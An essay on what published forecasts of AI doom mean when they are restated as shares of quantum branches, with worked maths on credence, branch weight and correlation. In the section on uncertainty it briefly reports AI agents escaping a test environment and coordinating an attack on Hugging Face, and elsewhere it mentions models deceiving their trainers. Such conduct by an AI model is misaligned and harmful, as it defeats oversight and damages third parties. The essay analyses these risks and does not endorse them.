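# Forecasts of AI doom and the share of quantum branches in which humanity survives

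## Three kinds of uncertainty behind one forecast

P(doom) is the probability that a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or permanently taking control away from humanity. Usage varies, but "doom" has only this meaning here. Researchers, company founders and journalists now share such figures in public, and some people restate them in terms of quantum physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps dividing into separate histories. A 50 percent chance of surviving advanced AI doesn't imply that humanity survives in half of these histories, though that might be true. Two bets unrelated to AI show why.

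### Two bets at even odds

A physicist prepares an electron so that measuring its spin is equally likely to give "up" or "down", and a gambler bets ten pounds at even odds on "up". The gambler bets another ten pounds, also at even odds, that the binary digit of pi at position 10^30 is 1 rather than 0. Nobody has calculated that digit, and no existing computer could do so in a lifetime.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). One way to find a credence is to find the odds at which the person would willingly take either side of a bet. The gambler would take either side of both bets at even odds, so her credence is one half in each. But people can have different credences in the same claim. Someone with a vastly better computer could have a credence of 0 or 1 about the digit. For the electron, on the standard understanding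 of quantum mechanics, nothing the gambler could learn beforehand would give her a better credence than one half.

Quantum mechanics gives each possible result of measuring the electron an amplitude, which is a complex number. In the textbook account, measurement picks out one result and the other disappears. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that both results remain. On his account, the measuring device, the physicist and then the surroundings become correlated with the electron, and the world divides into histories that no longer affect one another. The result is "up" in one history and "down" in another, and the physicist in each saw that history's result. Each history is called a branch, or Everett branch. Its branch weight is the squared size of its amplitude and plays the role of its physical probability. If the amplitudes are $a$ and $b$, the weights are $|a|^2$ and $|b|^2$, which add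 up to 1. The gambler's electron has amplitudes of size $1/\sqrt{2}$, so each result has a weight of one half.

The physicist could also prepare an electron with a weight of 0.9 on "up" and 0.1 on "down". A "share of branches" always means a share of this weight, not of the number of branches. That number has no clear meaning, because stray particles keep splitting every branch further and there is no natural place to stop counting. Physicists and philosophers still argue about why the weight, which is the squared amplitude, should determine what a person in a branch expects to see. But every interpretation uses this rule to predict experiments, which is all we need for the question about doom.

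After the electron bet, the gambler has won in branches that carry half the weight and lost in the rest. After the pi bet, she has either won in every branch or lost in every branch, because the digit is the same in all of them. The electron is a quantum coin, and the digit, an unknown mathematical fact, is a logical coin.

For a single bet with her own money, a gambler who can't calculate the digit can seemingly treat the coins alike, since the fair odds are the same and so is the expected gain of zero. But the coins differ in the share of branches in which she wins. She knows in advance that the share is one half for the electron, whereas for pi it is either 0 or 1, so she can rule out one half.

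All of this also works without many worlds. If there is one world with real chance in it, the electron has an objective chance of one half of giving "up", and "objective chance" replaces "share of branches". The objective chance that the digit is a 1 is still 0 or 1, and the gambler's credence is still one half.

*Making Sense of P(doom)* applies this split to AI. It separates an objective probability, the measure of quantum timelines in which doom occurs, from the credence people use to make decisions. It compares the two to a patient's true risk of cancer and the estimate on which the patient acts. The page also says a deadline is essential, because the probability of doom by a given date can only rise as the date moves later. Yet it says a longer time frame does not raise the objective probability, because the branching structure is fixed from the start. These claims are consistent only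 if the second is about the whole tree of branches, which stays the same while a later deadline includes more of its doomed branches. The cancer comparison is fair but omits the most important possibility here, that the objective probability may be close to 0 or 1 while the best available credence is near the middle.

### Where doubt about AI comes from

Some of the uncertainty about AI is logical, meaning that reasoning or calculation alone could settle it, as with the digit of pi. Training a neural network is a very long calculation that turns starting numbers, data and a rule for updating into a finished network. Those inputs determine whether a network that behaves as its makers intend on its training examples will also do so in a specified situation unlike any of them. Nobody can do the calculation ahead of time for a system that doesn't exist yet.

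Developers usually draw a network's starting numbers at random, so labs in two branches might use the same method and end up with different networks. But the fraction of random starts that lead to a safe network is a mathematical fact, the same in every branch. If that fraction is 0.999 or 0.001, the draw hardly matters. If it is near one half and the draws differ between branches, about half of the branches using that method get a safe network.

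Mathematicians have started to work on part of this problem. Jacob Tsimerman announced, just after receiving a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026, that he was moving into AI safety, and in September he announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explained that he joined its advisory panel because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, not because he shared Tsimerman's alarm. A theorem about when training generalises safely would reduce that kind of ignorance. It would change what people do once they know it, but not the conditions under which training generalises safely.

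Other doubts can be settled by investigation rather than calculation, such as what a lab has built but not released, or what a government has decided in private. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Before the investigation, outsiders could reasonably have disagreed about how many agents had joined, but the number was already fixed and was the same in every branch that split off in the meantime.

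This kind of sharing depends on the branching date, the moment from which one starts counting branches. Moving that date back makes some shared facts vary between branches, though a digit of pi is shared whatever the date. For example, branches that divided well before July 2026 may contain no attack.

The remaining uncertainty comes from events after the branching date that go differently in different branches. An engineer may or may not notice an odd line in a log, and a close election may go either way. Early in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Insiders had been giving such warnings for years. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, found it unclear why this one drew such a strong reaction, and suggested the timing (it came after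 the Hugging Face attack) or possibly the exclamation mark. If things that slight decide when the public pays attention, branches that split in August 2026 may differ a good deal in how alarmed people are. They would not necessarily differ in whether humanity survives, and some writers argue that almost no event this small could affect that.

Larger events are better candidates for making survival differ between branches. According to Gowers, Tsimerman concedes that something like an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety in the short term than a better theory. Governments might sign such a treaty in one branch and walk out of the talks in another.

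Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a very capable AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Uncertainty about it is partly logical and partly empirical. Once someone specifies a training method, its data and the situations the system will face, the result follows by calculation. But the difficulty in practice also depends on empirical facts, such as what human writing and feedback exist to train on, which chips and network designs the labs have committed to, and how well human checkers spot deceptive answers. A researcher who trains a small model and watches it misbehave is both making an observation and doing the calculation for a case small enough to run. If she applies the result to a much larger model, she is extrapolating beyond what she has calculated or observed.

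This blur does little harm to the question about branches, because both parts are shared facts for branches that divide from today. The response to the difficulty, however, may differ between branches. Labs may choose different methods, some easier to make safe than others, and a hard problem might still be solved in a branch where people had ten more years to work on it. *Not Even Wrong*, the Cosmos Institute's critical essay on P(doom), runs shared facts and responses together when it says that we can infer little about how well alignment solutions will generalise or how geopolitical actors will respond from evidence that narrow fine-tuning can cause broader misalignment. How well the solutions generalise is mostly a shared fact, but governments' responses could well vary between branches.

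### Published estimates of doom

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone was "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported. He called it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1 percent, and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The same month, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gave his range as 10 to 20 percent and quoted him telling CNN that people who produce such numbers are "really just making a wild guess". In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attacked the figure as unscientific. Hinton replied that nobody could accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*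 (2026).

Others give higher estimates. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, said in October that it looked "more than 50%" likely to him that humanity doesn't have a decade, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the probability of extinction at about one half and compared it to a coin toss in an interview released this autumn by the nonprofit Palisade Research.

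The broadest source is a survey series by the research group AI Impacts. Its latest round, answered in December 2024 and published in September 2026, covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent, with about a tenth of the invited researchers responding. The median was 5 percent in the 2023 round.

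Deadlines and definitions differ from one figure to the next. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly in the body, but the summary at the top has "this decade", which cuts the window from ten years to three or four. Harford reports that AI forecasters in a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 percent, but that would be a catastrophe, not doom. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62 percent chance by 2050 of an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

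A careful reader can correct for all that, but it is harder to work out which kind of uncertainty each figure expresses, because none of the forecasts specifies it. Irving's coin toss could express quantum or logical uncertainty. Hinton's explanation to the BBC, that humanity has never made beings that may soon be smarter than itself, is compatible with any kind. Soares perhaps provides the strongest clue, as co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Taken literally, the title leaves little doubt about alignment with anything like present methods, so most of his remaining uncertainty would concern whether and when somebody builds superintelligence. That is an inference from the title, however, and Soares did not give it as an explanation of his number.

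AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method explains that respondents saw one of four versions of the question about doom, which differed in, for example, time limit and how bad the outcome had to be. The 2023 medians were 5 percent for three versions and 10 percent for the fourth. The answers are therefore fairly robust to wording, but no version separated a credence from an objective chance. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models the general question and also requested a likely cause, a short explanation and a 90 percent interval around the probability. Of these, the interval comes closest to separating credence from chance. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that every branch is doomed and 0.9 that none is would report a probability of 10 percent, and so would someone certain that doom is a quantum event with a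 10 percent chance, because a forecast is at best an average over the shares of doomed branches that the forecaster thinks possible. If asked for a 90 percent interval for the doomed share, the first would have to give 0 to 100 percent, while the second would give an interval with no width.

The Cosmos Institute essay is harsher, arguing that every P(doom) is a subjective probability with no collection of similar events to check it against, and that no outcome could ever show a figure of 30 percent to be wrong. The complaint about checking seems right whether or not one accepts many-worlds, since nobody can inspect other branches. But if many-worlds is true, the collection does exist, and the share of branches from any given date in which humanity survives has a definite value. Forecasters could therefore state what their number estimates, even if nobody can test it.

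The spread of opinion among forecasters does not show how much the future varies across branches. If a hundred people gave their credence that the far digit of pi is a 1, going by their hunches, the answers might run from 0.1 to 0.9, yet the digit would be the same in every branch. A hundred physicists asked about the electron would all answer one half, even though the branches would divide evenly.

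Estimates vary widely. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers' quartiles were 1, 10 and 25 percent, which Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among people arriving at a Harvard event on the subject, against 16.2 percent for researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. It attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, changes in the question and the passage of time. All these figures describe the opinions of people in one branch. The December 2024 survey's mean of 18.3 percent is also an average of opinions, so it doesn't show that we die in 18 percent of timelines.

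## Reading a forecast as a share of surviving branches

There is still a good argument for treating a forecast and a share of branches as one number. Suppose two hospital treatments each carry a one-in-ten risk of death. In one, the danger is an allergy that no test can detect beforehand. In the other, a machine gives a fatal dose if a certain atom decays within a minute. A patient who accepts many-worlds expects the machine to kill her in branches with a tenth of the total weight. Like the gambler with her two coins, she has no obvious reason to treat the two risks differently, and quantum probabilities seem to guide belief and action just as ordinary ones do.

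The argument is stronger if everyday chance has a quantum origin, and some of it plausibly does. In a lottery machine, for example, each ball weighs about 3 grams, and quantum mechanics makes its position uncertain by something on the order of $10^{-16}$ metres over a tenth of a second, which is less than the width of a proton. When two balls collide, a tiny difference in where they touch changes the angle at which they part, and by the next collision the uncertainty has grown perhaps five- or tenfold. By this rough arithmetic, the uncertainty is as wide as the ball after fifteen to twenty collisions, and the machine tumbles the balls for longer than that. Branches that split just before the machine started should therefore contain different winning numbers, with weights that match the advertised odds.

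Someone who generalises from the lottery can say that a 10 percent chance of anything is the same as a tenth of the branch weight. A participant in a thread of short posts by dotsam on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise concluded that people can treat the fraction of worlds as equivalent to probability, so they would have little reason to change anything if many-worlds turned out to be true.

The generalisation fails for a lottery draw that has already happened. Someone who watches a recording of last night's draw without having heard the result should use the same odds as someone who watches a draw live. But the winning number is the same in every branch that has split from hers since the draw, so her ticket has won in all of those branches or in none of them. This is true even if a quantum event decided the draw.

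### Worlds that are not branches

The word "world" can mean a possible future or a quantum branch, so the two are easy to confuse. KvmanThinking (2025) posted the question *What are the surviving worlds like?* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, under the tags for both AI and the many-worlds interpretation. One user answered that a nuclear war, a bioweapon or something similar had set progress back without wiping humanity out, and that the delay had let people come up with something better. This only has to be possible to work as a guess about how humanity might survive. For it to describe real branches, such a disaster has to happen in some branches and not in others, and the branches where it happens have to carry enough weight to be worth discussing.

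Most people who write "in worlds where alignment is easy" are borrowing the idea of possible worlds from philosophy and logic, not referring to quantum branches. A possible world is a complete way that things could be. A person spreads her credences over the worlds compatible with what she knows, and evidence rules some of them out. The gambler wins her bet on pi in half of her possible worlds, but not in half of the quantum branches.

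Someone can accept many-worlds and still keep these two ideas apart. The LessWrong user sisyphus, in *All of sisyphus's Comments + Replies*, thinks many-worlds is probably true but that probability is subjective and unrelated to whether many-worlds is true. That seems right about the far digit of pi but too strong about the electron. If a physicist knows she has prepared an electron with a weight of 0.9 on "up" and still gives "up" a credence of one half, she has made a mistake. Most people who believe in many-worlds would say it is a mistake because her credence doesn't match the weight.

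Two other forum users disagreed about what a very gloomy forecast implies. One claimed that some branches will contain survivors unless the probability of annihilation is exactly 100 percent, so a 99 percent chance of annihilation guarantees survivors in 1 percent of worlds. The other replied that, if "worlds" meant branches, this was an excellent example of a common error. The error is to treat all our uncertainty as uncertainty about which future branch we will find ourselves in, and to ignore our uncertainty about deterministic processes already in motion.

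The objector illustrated this with a computer program that runs for ten minutes and should return 63. If a mistake in the code makes it return 62, it will also return 62 on the next run and in practically every branch that descends from the start of the calculation. A programmer who was 90 percent confident in the code beforehand was therefore uncertain about a logical fact, not predicting that the program would return 63 in 90 percent of branches.

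The claim that humanity survives in 1 percent of branches would be true if the 99 percent were an objective chance of doom, and its defender said, when pressed, that talking about Everett branches means talking about objective probability. But any 99 percent a forecaster can offer is a credence, and she could not convert it into an objective chance without already knowing that chance.

Humanity almost certainly survives in at least one branch, but this weaker claim doesn't support the figure of 1 percent, which might be too large by thousands of orders of magnitude. Another participant in the same discussion illustrated the weaker claim with computer errors. If cosmic rays flip a given piece of memory with probability $10^{-12}$, and a calculation fails only if 200 such flips coincide, then it fails with probability $10^{-2400}$. Nobody will ever see this failure, but it does happen in some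 branches. A planet full of people, weather and half-finished technology offers far more room for lucky accidents than an error-corrected computer. Here and below, "all branches" and "no branches" therefore mean all or none apart from a share too small to matter.

### The forecast as an expected share

A forecast is still exactly related to the share of branches in which humanity survives. The surviving share, $F$, is the fraction of total branch weight, counted for now from today, in which humanity survives advanced AI. Nobody knows its value. A forecaster's credence that humanity survives is $p$.

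The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1980 that credence should follow known chance. If someone knows that an event has an objective chance of 0.3, and has no inside information about how it turns out, her credence in it should be 0.3. He called this the Principal Principle. A forecaster who somehow knew that $F$ was 0.3 would accordingly have to set $p$ at 0.3. Forecasters don't know $F$, but they can divide their credence among its possible values and take the average. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.4 that alignment is so hard that only a tenth of the weight survives, and 0.6 that it is manageable and seven tenths survive. Her credence in survival should be $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.46$. In general, with credence $c_i$ in each possible value $f_i$,

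$$p = \sum_i c_i f_i = E[F]$$

where $E[F]$ is the expected value of $F$.

Believers in many-worlds reach the same formula by a product rule. The credence that a theory is true and that one will find oneself in a certain kind of branch is the credence in the theory multiplied by the weight the theory gives such branches. Suppose a physicist finds two theories equally credible, and for some electron the first gives "up" a weight of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.5. Her credence that the first theory is true and she will see "up" is 0.45, and her credence that the second is true and she will see "up" is 0.25, so her total credence in "up" should be 0.7. If she then sees "down", she rules out the "up" cases and rescales the others, and her credence in the first theory falls from one half to one sixth. If the two theories are instead two opinions about alignment difficulty, and "up" is survival,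 her credence of 0.7 is a forecast of survival.

This rule is controversial. Adlam (2015) argues against it in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, using Hilary Greaves' name for it, "Extended Conditionalization". She imagines a person who is duplicated, with the two copies sent to different places. When one copy finds out where she is, she learns nothing else about the world, because she already knew there would be a copy in each place. Adlam argues that if many-worlds is true, a physicist who reads a measurement result is in the same position. If information purely about one's own location should never change one's credence in anything else, no experimental result can favour many-worlds quantum mechanics over another theory that allows the same result. Extended Conditionalization avoids this by letting such information count. But Adlam thinks rules of this type have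 a problem when the number of places where one might be grows over time, because credence in a hypothesis can then rise merely because it contains many copies of the observer.

Adlam's argument is mostly about what people may conclude after seeing which branch they are in, whereas a forecast comes before the outcome and requires only the multiplication and the sum in the formula for $p$. The piling up also seems less threatening here, since the weights within each hypothesis add up to 1 however often the branches divide. But if Adlam is right, believers in many-worlds have no good evidence for the weights, and so no good reason to put them into the sum.

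*One world versus many* (Kent, 2013) challenges the weights more directly. Kent constructs simple many-worlds models in which branch weights play no part in rational decisions or in testing theories, and he concludes that the mathematics alone doesn't give weights such a role, so it has to be argued for. The best-known attempt to do so is by the philosopher David Wallace, who proposed axioms for rational choice in a branching world and claimed to derive the usual quantum probabilities from them. Kent answers that a person can break some of these axioms and still have a coherent strategy. Defenders of many-worlds complain of a double standard, since nobody has a satisfying account of probability in a single world either. Kent grants that there is a question about what it would mean to say that the universe had a probability of 0.00038 of turning out as it did, but he thinks many-worlds is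 worse off.

He also offers a way to do without chance. The results of all the random events in the universe could be the output of a fixed rule applied to one long string of 0s and 1s. The string is a fact about the world, like a constant of nature, and the theory makes no prediction about it. If the rule assigns strings to outcomes in proportion to the quantum probabilities, which Kent's construction allows, then "the surviving share" can still mean the fraction of possible strings on which humanity survives. To use that fraction as a guide, a forecaster would have to add her own assumption that she should find every string equally credible.

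So $p = E[F]$ depends on a premise that some philosophers and physicists reject for many-worlds. Readers who share their doubts can treat $F$ as an objective chance in a single world, the kind of chance Lewis had in mind, and the arithmetic stays the same.

### From an expected share to an actual one

An expected share of 0.5 does not imply that the actual share is 0.5. A couple with even odds of having twins or no children will have one child on average, but they can be certain that they won't have exactly one. Similarly, someone who thinks there are even odds that alignment is easy enough for every branch to succeed or too hard for any to do so should expect a share of 0.5 on average, but be certain that the actual share is either 0 or 1.

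A forecast limits what its author can believe about $F$, because the expected share can't be low if she has much credence in high shares. By Markov's inequality, her credence that $F$ is at least $a$ can be no greater than $p/a$, for any share $a$. Someone who gives humanity a 1 percent chance of survival can have a credence of at most 2 percent that half or more of the branch weight survives. Similarly, someone who puts doom at 10 percent can have a credence of at most 20 percent that half or more of the weight is doomed, and at most 10 percent that all of it is. A forecast of 50 percent is compatible with almost any opinion about $F$, so long as the expected share is 50 percent.

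Perhaps people keep reading forecasts as shares of branches because the mistake does little harm in ordinary forecasting. Someone who bets on a thousand binary digits of pi that nobody has calculated will find that about 500 of them are 1s, and the digits are the same in every branch. A calibrated forecaster (one whose 50 percent predictions come true about half the time) can't tell from her record whether she has been betting on measurements of electrons or on digits of pi. With many separate questions, the ignorance about each one averages out within a single branch. AI doom is one question, or a few tightly connected ones, so ignorance about it can't average out this way.

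### Three forecasters who say 50 percent

Three forecasters, Anna, Bashir and Carol, each give humanity a 50 percent chance of survival. Anna thinks that survival depends on events that will go differently in different branches, and she is certain that $F$ is 0.5. Bashir has no idea what $F$ is and spreads his credence evenly from 0 to 1, so he has a credence of 0.1 that $F$ is below 0.1, 0.1 that it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Carol thinks that survival depends entirely on an unknown fact about how neural networks learn, and she has a credence of 0.5 that $F$ is 0 and 0.5 that it is 1.

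No bet on humanity's survival could separate them, because all three would accept the same odds. What separates them is how far the outcome in one branch would tell them about the outcome in another. Imagine drawing two branches at random, each with a probability equal to its weight. The cross-branch correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{p(1-p)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(F) = E[F^2] - p^2$ is the variance of $F$ and measures how widely a forecaster spreads her credence around the average.

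This is the ordinary correlation coefficient from statistics. Score each of the two branches 1 if humanity survives there and 0 if it doesn't. For a known $F$, both score 1 with probability $F^2$, so the forecaster's credence that both survive is $E[F^2]$. Subtracting $p^2$, which it would be if the branches were unrelated, leaves $\mathrm{Var}(F)$ as the covariance of the two scores. Each score has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and dividing by this gives $\rho$. Because $F$ is never above 1, $F^2$ is never above $F$, so the variance can't exceed $p(1-p)$ and $\rho$ always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the forecaster is certain of $F$, and 1 when she is certain that $F$ is either 0 or 1. (For someone whose $p$ is itself 0 or 1, it is undefined.)

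Suppose an oracle could tell the forecasters that humanity survives in one randomly drawn branch. Their credence that it also survives in another would be

$$\frac{E[F^2]}{p} = p + \rho(1-p)$$

which gives the following results.

| Forecaster | Opinion about $F$ | $\mathrm{Var}(F)$ | Cross-branch correlation | Credence that a second branch survives if one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | certainly 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
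| Bashir | anywhere from 0 to 1, evenly | 1/12 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Carol | 0 or 1, at even odds | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

Anna learns nothing new, because she already knew that half of the weight survives, while Carol learns the whole answer. Bashir's two thirds is a result that Pierre-Simon Laplace found in the eighteenth century. Someone who spreads their credence evenly over the possible values of an unknown chance should give another success a probability of 2/3 after seeing one, and 11/12 after seeing ten in a row. The oracle is imaginary, since no report could cross between branches.

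The correlation $\rho$ matters more when the outcome is unlikely. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave doom a 10 percent chance. If an oracle reported that one randomly drawn branch ended in doom, the credence that a second one did too would be $0.1 + 0.9\rho$. That is 10 percent if the correlation is 0, 40 percent if it is 1/3, and 100 percent if it is 1.

Real opinions are probably mixtures. The user who objected to the guaranteed 1 percent gave some chance to humanity dying in every future branch, some to it surviving in every one, and some to the outcome depending on the branch. With made-up numbers, a forecaster might give these cases credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and put the surviving share at one half in the third case. Her credence in survival is $0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The expected value of $F^2$ is 0.375, so the variance is about 0.17 and the correlation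 about 0.70. If she learned that one branch survived, her credence that another did would rise from 0.45 to 0.83. She is closer to Carol than to Anna, even with a credence of 0.3 that the outcome depends on the branch, because the two extreme cases contribute most of the variance.

The correlation can change while the forecast stays the same. In a comment on *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that splitting the world into branches would not lower the overall subjective chance of existential catastrophe, but could raise the chance that at least some small fraction of branches survives. Suppose a government has to choose between two research programmes, one of which leads to safe AI and the other to doom. The same programme is safe in every branch, but officials have no idea which one it is. If they reason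 their way to a choice, and would reason the same way in nearly every branch, $F$ is close to 0 or 1, and their credence in each is one half. If they choose with a quantum coin, $F$ is certainly 0.5. Their credence in survival is 50 percent either way, but the coin moves them from Carol's position to Anna's. It raises their credence that at least a tenth of the weight survives from 0.5 to 1, and lowers their credence that at least nine tenths does from 0.5 to 0. Whether anybody should want that trade is a question about values.

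### The date from which branches are counted

So far $F$ has been the share counted from today, but it depends on the date from which we count. Suppose governments will hold talks on an AI treaty in 2028 and will sign it in half of the future branches, by weight. Suppose also that humanity survives in 80 percent of the weight that follows a signature and in 20 percent of the weight that follows a failure. Counted from today, $F$ is 0.5. Counted from the day after the talks, it is 0.8 for people in branches where governments signed and 0.2 for people in the rest.

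The share $F$ at one date is the weighted average of its values at any later date across the descendant branches, so its expected change is zero. If the later values averaged 0.6, today's value would already be 0.6. This makes $F$ a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Along any one branch, $F$ rises and falls with events. It reaches 0 if humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control, and it reaches or approaches 1 if the danger from advanced AI passes for good.

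These drifts can be long and misleading. If $F$ starts at 0.5 and moves in small steps, it will reach 0.9 at some point in five ninths of the branches by weight. A tenth of those, by weight, are still doomed. So in about one ninth of all doomed branches by weight, people lived for a while with nine tenths of the futures ahead of them safe. They could not have known this, because nobody can measure $F$ from inside a branch.

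The date also affects the correlation. Anna could accept the whole story about the treaty talks and have a share of 0.5 and a correlation of 0, counting from today. But for branches that divide the day after the talks, she now has to allow for a share of either 0.2 or 0.8. The variance is then 0.09 and the correlation 0.36, so learning that one such branch survived would raise her credence for another from 0.5 to 0.68. For branches that divide after humanity's survival is settled, the correlation is 1, because they all inherit the same ending. For Carol it is 1 from the start. Two people who disagree about whether branches end alike may therefore agree about the world but be counting from different dates, so it helps to ask which date each is using.

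Anna and Carol will also revise their forecasts for different reasons. If the talks collapse, Anna's credence in survival falls from 0.5 to 0.2 because the surviving share itself has fallen in her branch, while Carol's hardly changes. If a laboratory finds that its small models learn to deceive their trainers under every method it tries, Carol's credence might fall from 0.5 to 0.3, though in her view the share was 0 or 1 all along and the experiment did not change it. A published forecast could change for either reason, and forecasters seldom say which, so a change doesn't necessarily mean that any event has altered humanity's prospects.

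The formula $p = E[F]$ does not hold when the surviving share is counted from a past date. Lewis's principle excludes people who have information about how things turned out, and anyone alive in October 2026 has plenty about the branches that divided in 2000. She knows that in her own branch several companies built very capable systems within a few years of one another, and that swarms of agents have already escaped their makers' control. Perhaps 40 percent of the weight counted from 2000 developed similarly and has a surviving share of 0.5, while AI arrived more slowly in the remaining 60 percent, where the share is 0.9. Then the surviving share counted from 2000 is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$, but a forecaster today should still say 50 percent. Someone reassured by how well humanity is doing across "the timelines" may be counting branches that split from this one before the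 danger arose.

### What "x percent of timelines survive" can mean

In the table below, x percent is the speaker's credence that humanity survives advanced AI. Branch shares are counted from today unless the entry gives another date.

| Possible meaning | Does a forecast of x percent support it? |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives in x percent of the possibilities that fit what the speaker knows, weighted by credence | Yes. This is the forecast in other words and makes no claim about physics |
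| The expected surviving share is x percent | Yes, if credence should follow branch weight or objective chance |
| The surviving share is x percent | Only if the speaker is certain of the share, as Anna is |
| There is an x percent chance that nearly all branches survive, and otherwise nearly none do | Only if the speaker thinks that a shared fact decides the outcome, as Carol does |
| At least one branch survives | Almost certainly true whatever the forecast, but the weight may be negligible |
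| Humanity survives in x percent of the number of branches | No. The number of branches has no clear meaning |
| Humanity survives in x percent of the weight counted from a date in the past | No. The forecast relies on what has happened in this branch since then |

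## The view that nearly all branches end the same way

Carol's opinion, that either nearly all of the branch weight survives or nearly none does, has a real advocate in Nate Soares. He stated it in a 2022 comment under a post of his own on decision theory. The post argued against the hope that an AI with goals of its own would leave humanity a few stars as part of a bargain. One reader asked about neighbouring branches. If alignment isn't completely impossible, the reader suggested, the branches where humanity succeeds should have a weight roughly comparable to those where it fails. Survivors could then set aside resources for whatever the AIs in the other branches wanted, provided those AIs spared their humans. (Nothing can pass between branches, so each side would have to work out what the other would do.)

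Soares replied that giving humanity a 20 percent chance of success is different from thinking that 20 percent of the branches starting from here succeed. He guessed that the result is "grossly overdetermined", meaning that small chance events would almost never change it, and that people are uncertain about, and fighting for, which way it is determined. Someone who shares this guess and gives humanity a 20 percent chance has a credence of 0.2 that $F$ is close to 1, and 0.8 that it is close to 0. The proposed bargain then fails, because whenever most branches need rescuing, almost none survive to rescue them. If $F$ were certainly 0.2, the surviving branches would have a quarter as much weight as the doomed ones and could give up something to rescue them.

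Deliberate effort, unlike small chance events, can help determine the outcome even if nearly all branches end the same way. If researchers work on alignment for reasons that hold in nearly every branch, they do the work in nearly every branch.

Soares compared the situation to the speed of light. We should probably give more than a billionth of our credence to the possibility that something can break the light-speed limit, but we don't expect one photon in a billion to break it, because our uncertainty is about whether the law is wrong, and the law is the same for every photon. An LED bulb emits something like $10^{19}$ photons a second, so at that rate about ten billion would break the limit every second, and physicists would have noticed.

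The comparison illustrates well how a credence can differ from a frequency, but it is less help on whether they differ for AI. Photons are alike in every way that matters to the speed limit, while branches can differ in who builds advanced AI, when, and how carefully. Also, if nothing can exceed the limit, no photon does, but if something can, perhaps only a few photons do, in some exotic apparatus. Likewise, if alignment is impossible, nobody in any branch achieves it, but if it is possible, people in some branches may still fail. So someone who thinks that $F$ is close to 0 or 1 needs a reason to think that, if alignment is possible, almost everybody will achieve it.

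### From a shared problem to a shared ending

Soares only guessed in the comment, but he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have published most of the parts of an argument for that guess.

The argument starts from the premise that alignment is equally difficult for everyone who uses the same methods. In 2023 Anthropic described three scenarios for this difficulty. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. $F$ should be close to 1 in the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one it depends on whether people refrain from building. The intermediate scenario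 leaves the most room for branches to differ, because some may make the effort while others don't.

Yudkowsky is near the pessimistic end, but his reasons involve time as well as mathematics. In *AGI Ruin* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person at most mental work), he writes that none of the difficulties he lists is impossible to solve in principle. He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, and that people with a hundred years of unlimited retries could find out which ideas work. But he expects people to have a deadline and only one try at the first system able to kill everyone. Whether the problem is too hard in a given branch therefore also depends on how much time people there have.

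Yudkowsky thinks competition sets the deadline for making AI safe. Graphics chips are widely available and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving, so he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. If the powerful developers all hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stops across the whole Earth. It also doesn't help if one developer builds a weak, harmless system, because someone else will build a stronger one. If he is right, the kinds of things most likely to vary between branches, such as which lab is ahead and how cautious its managers are, make little difference to the outcome.

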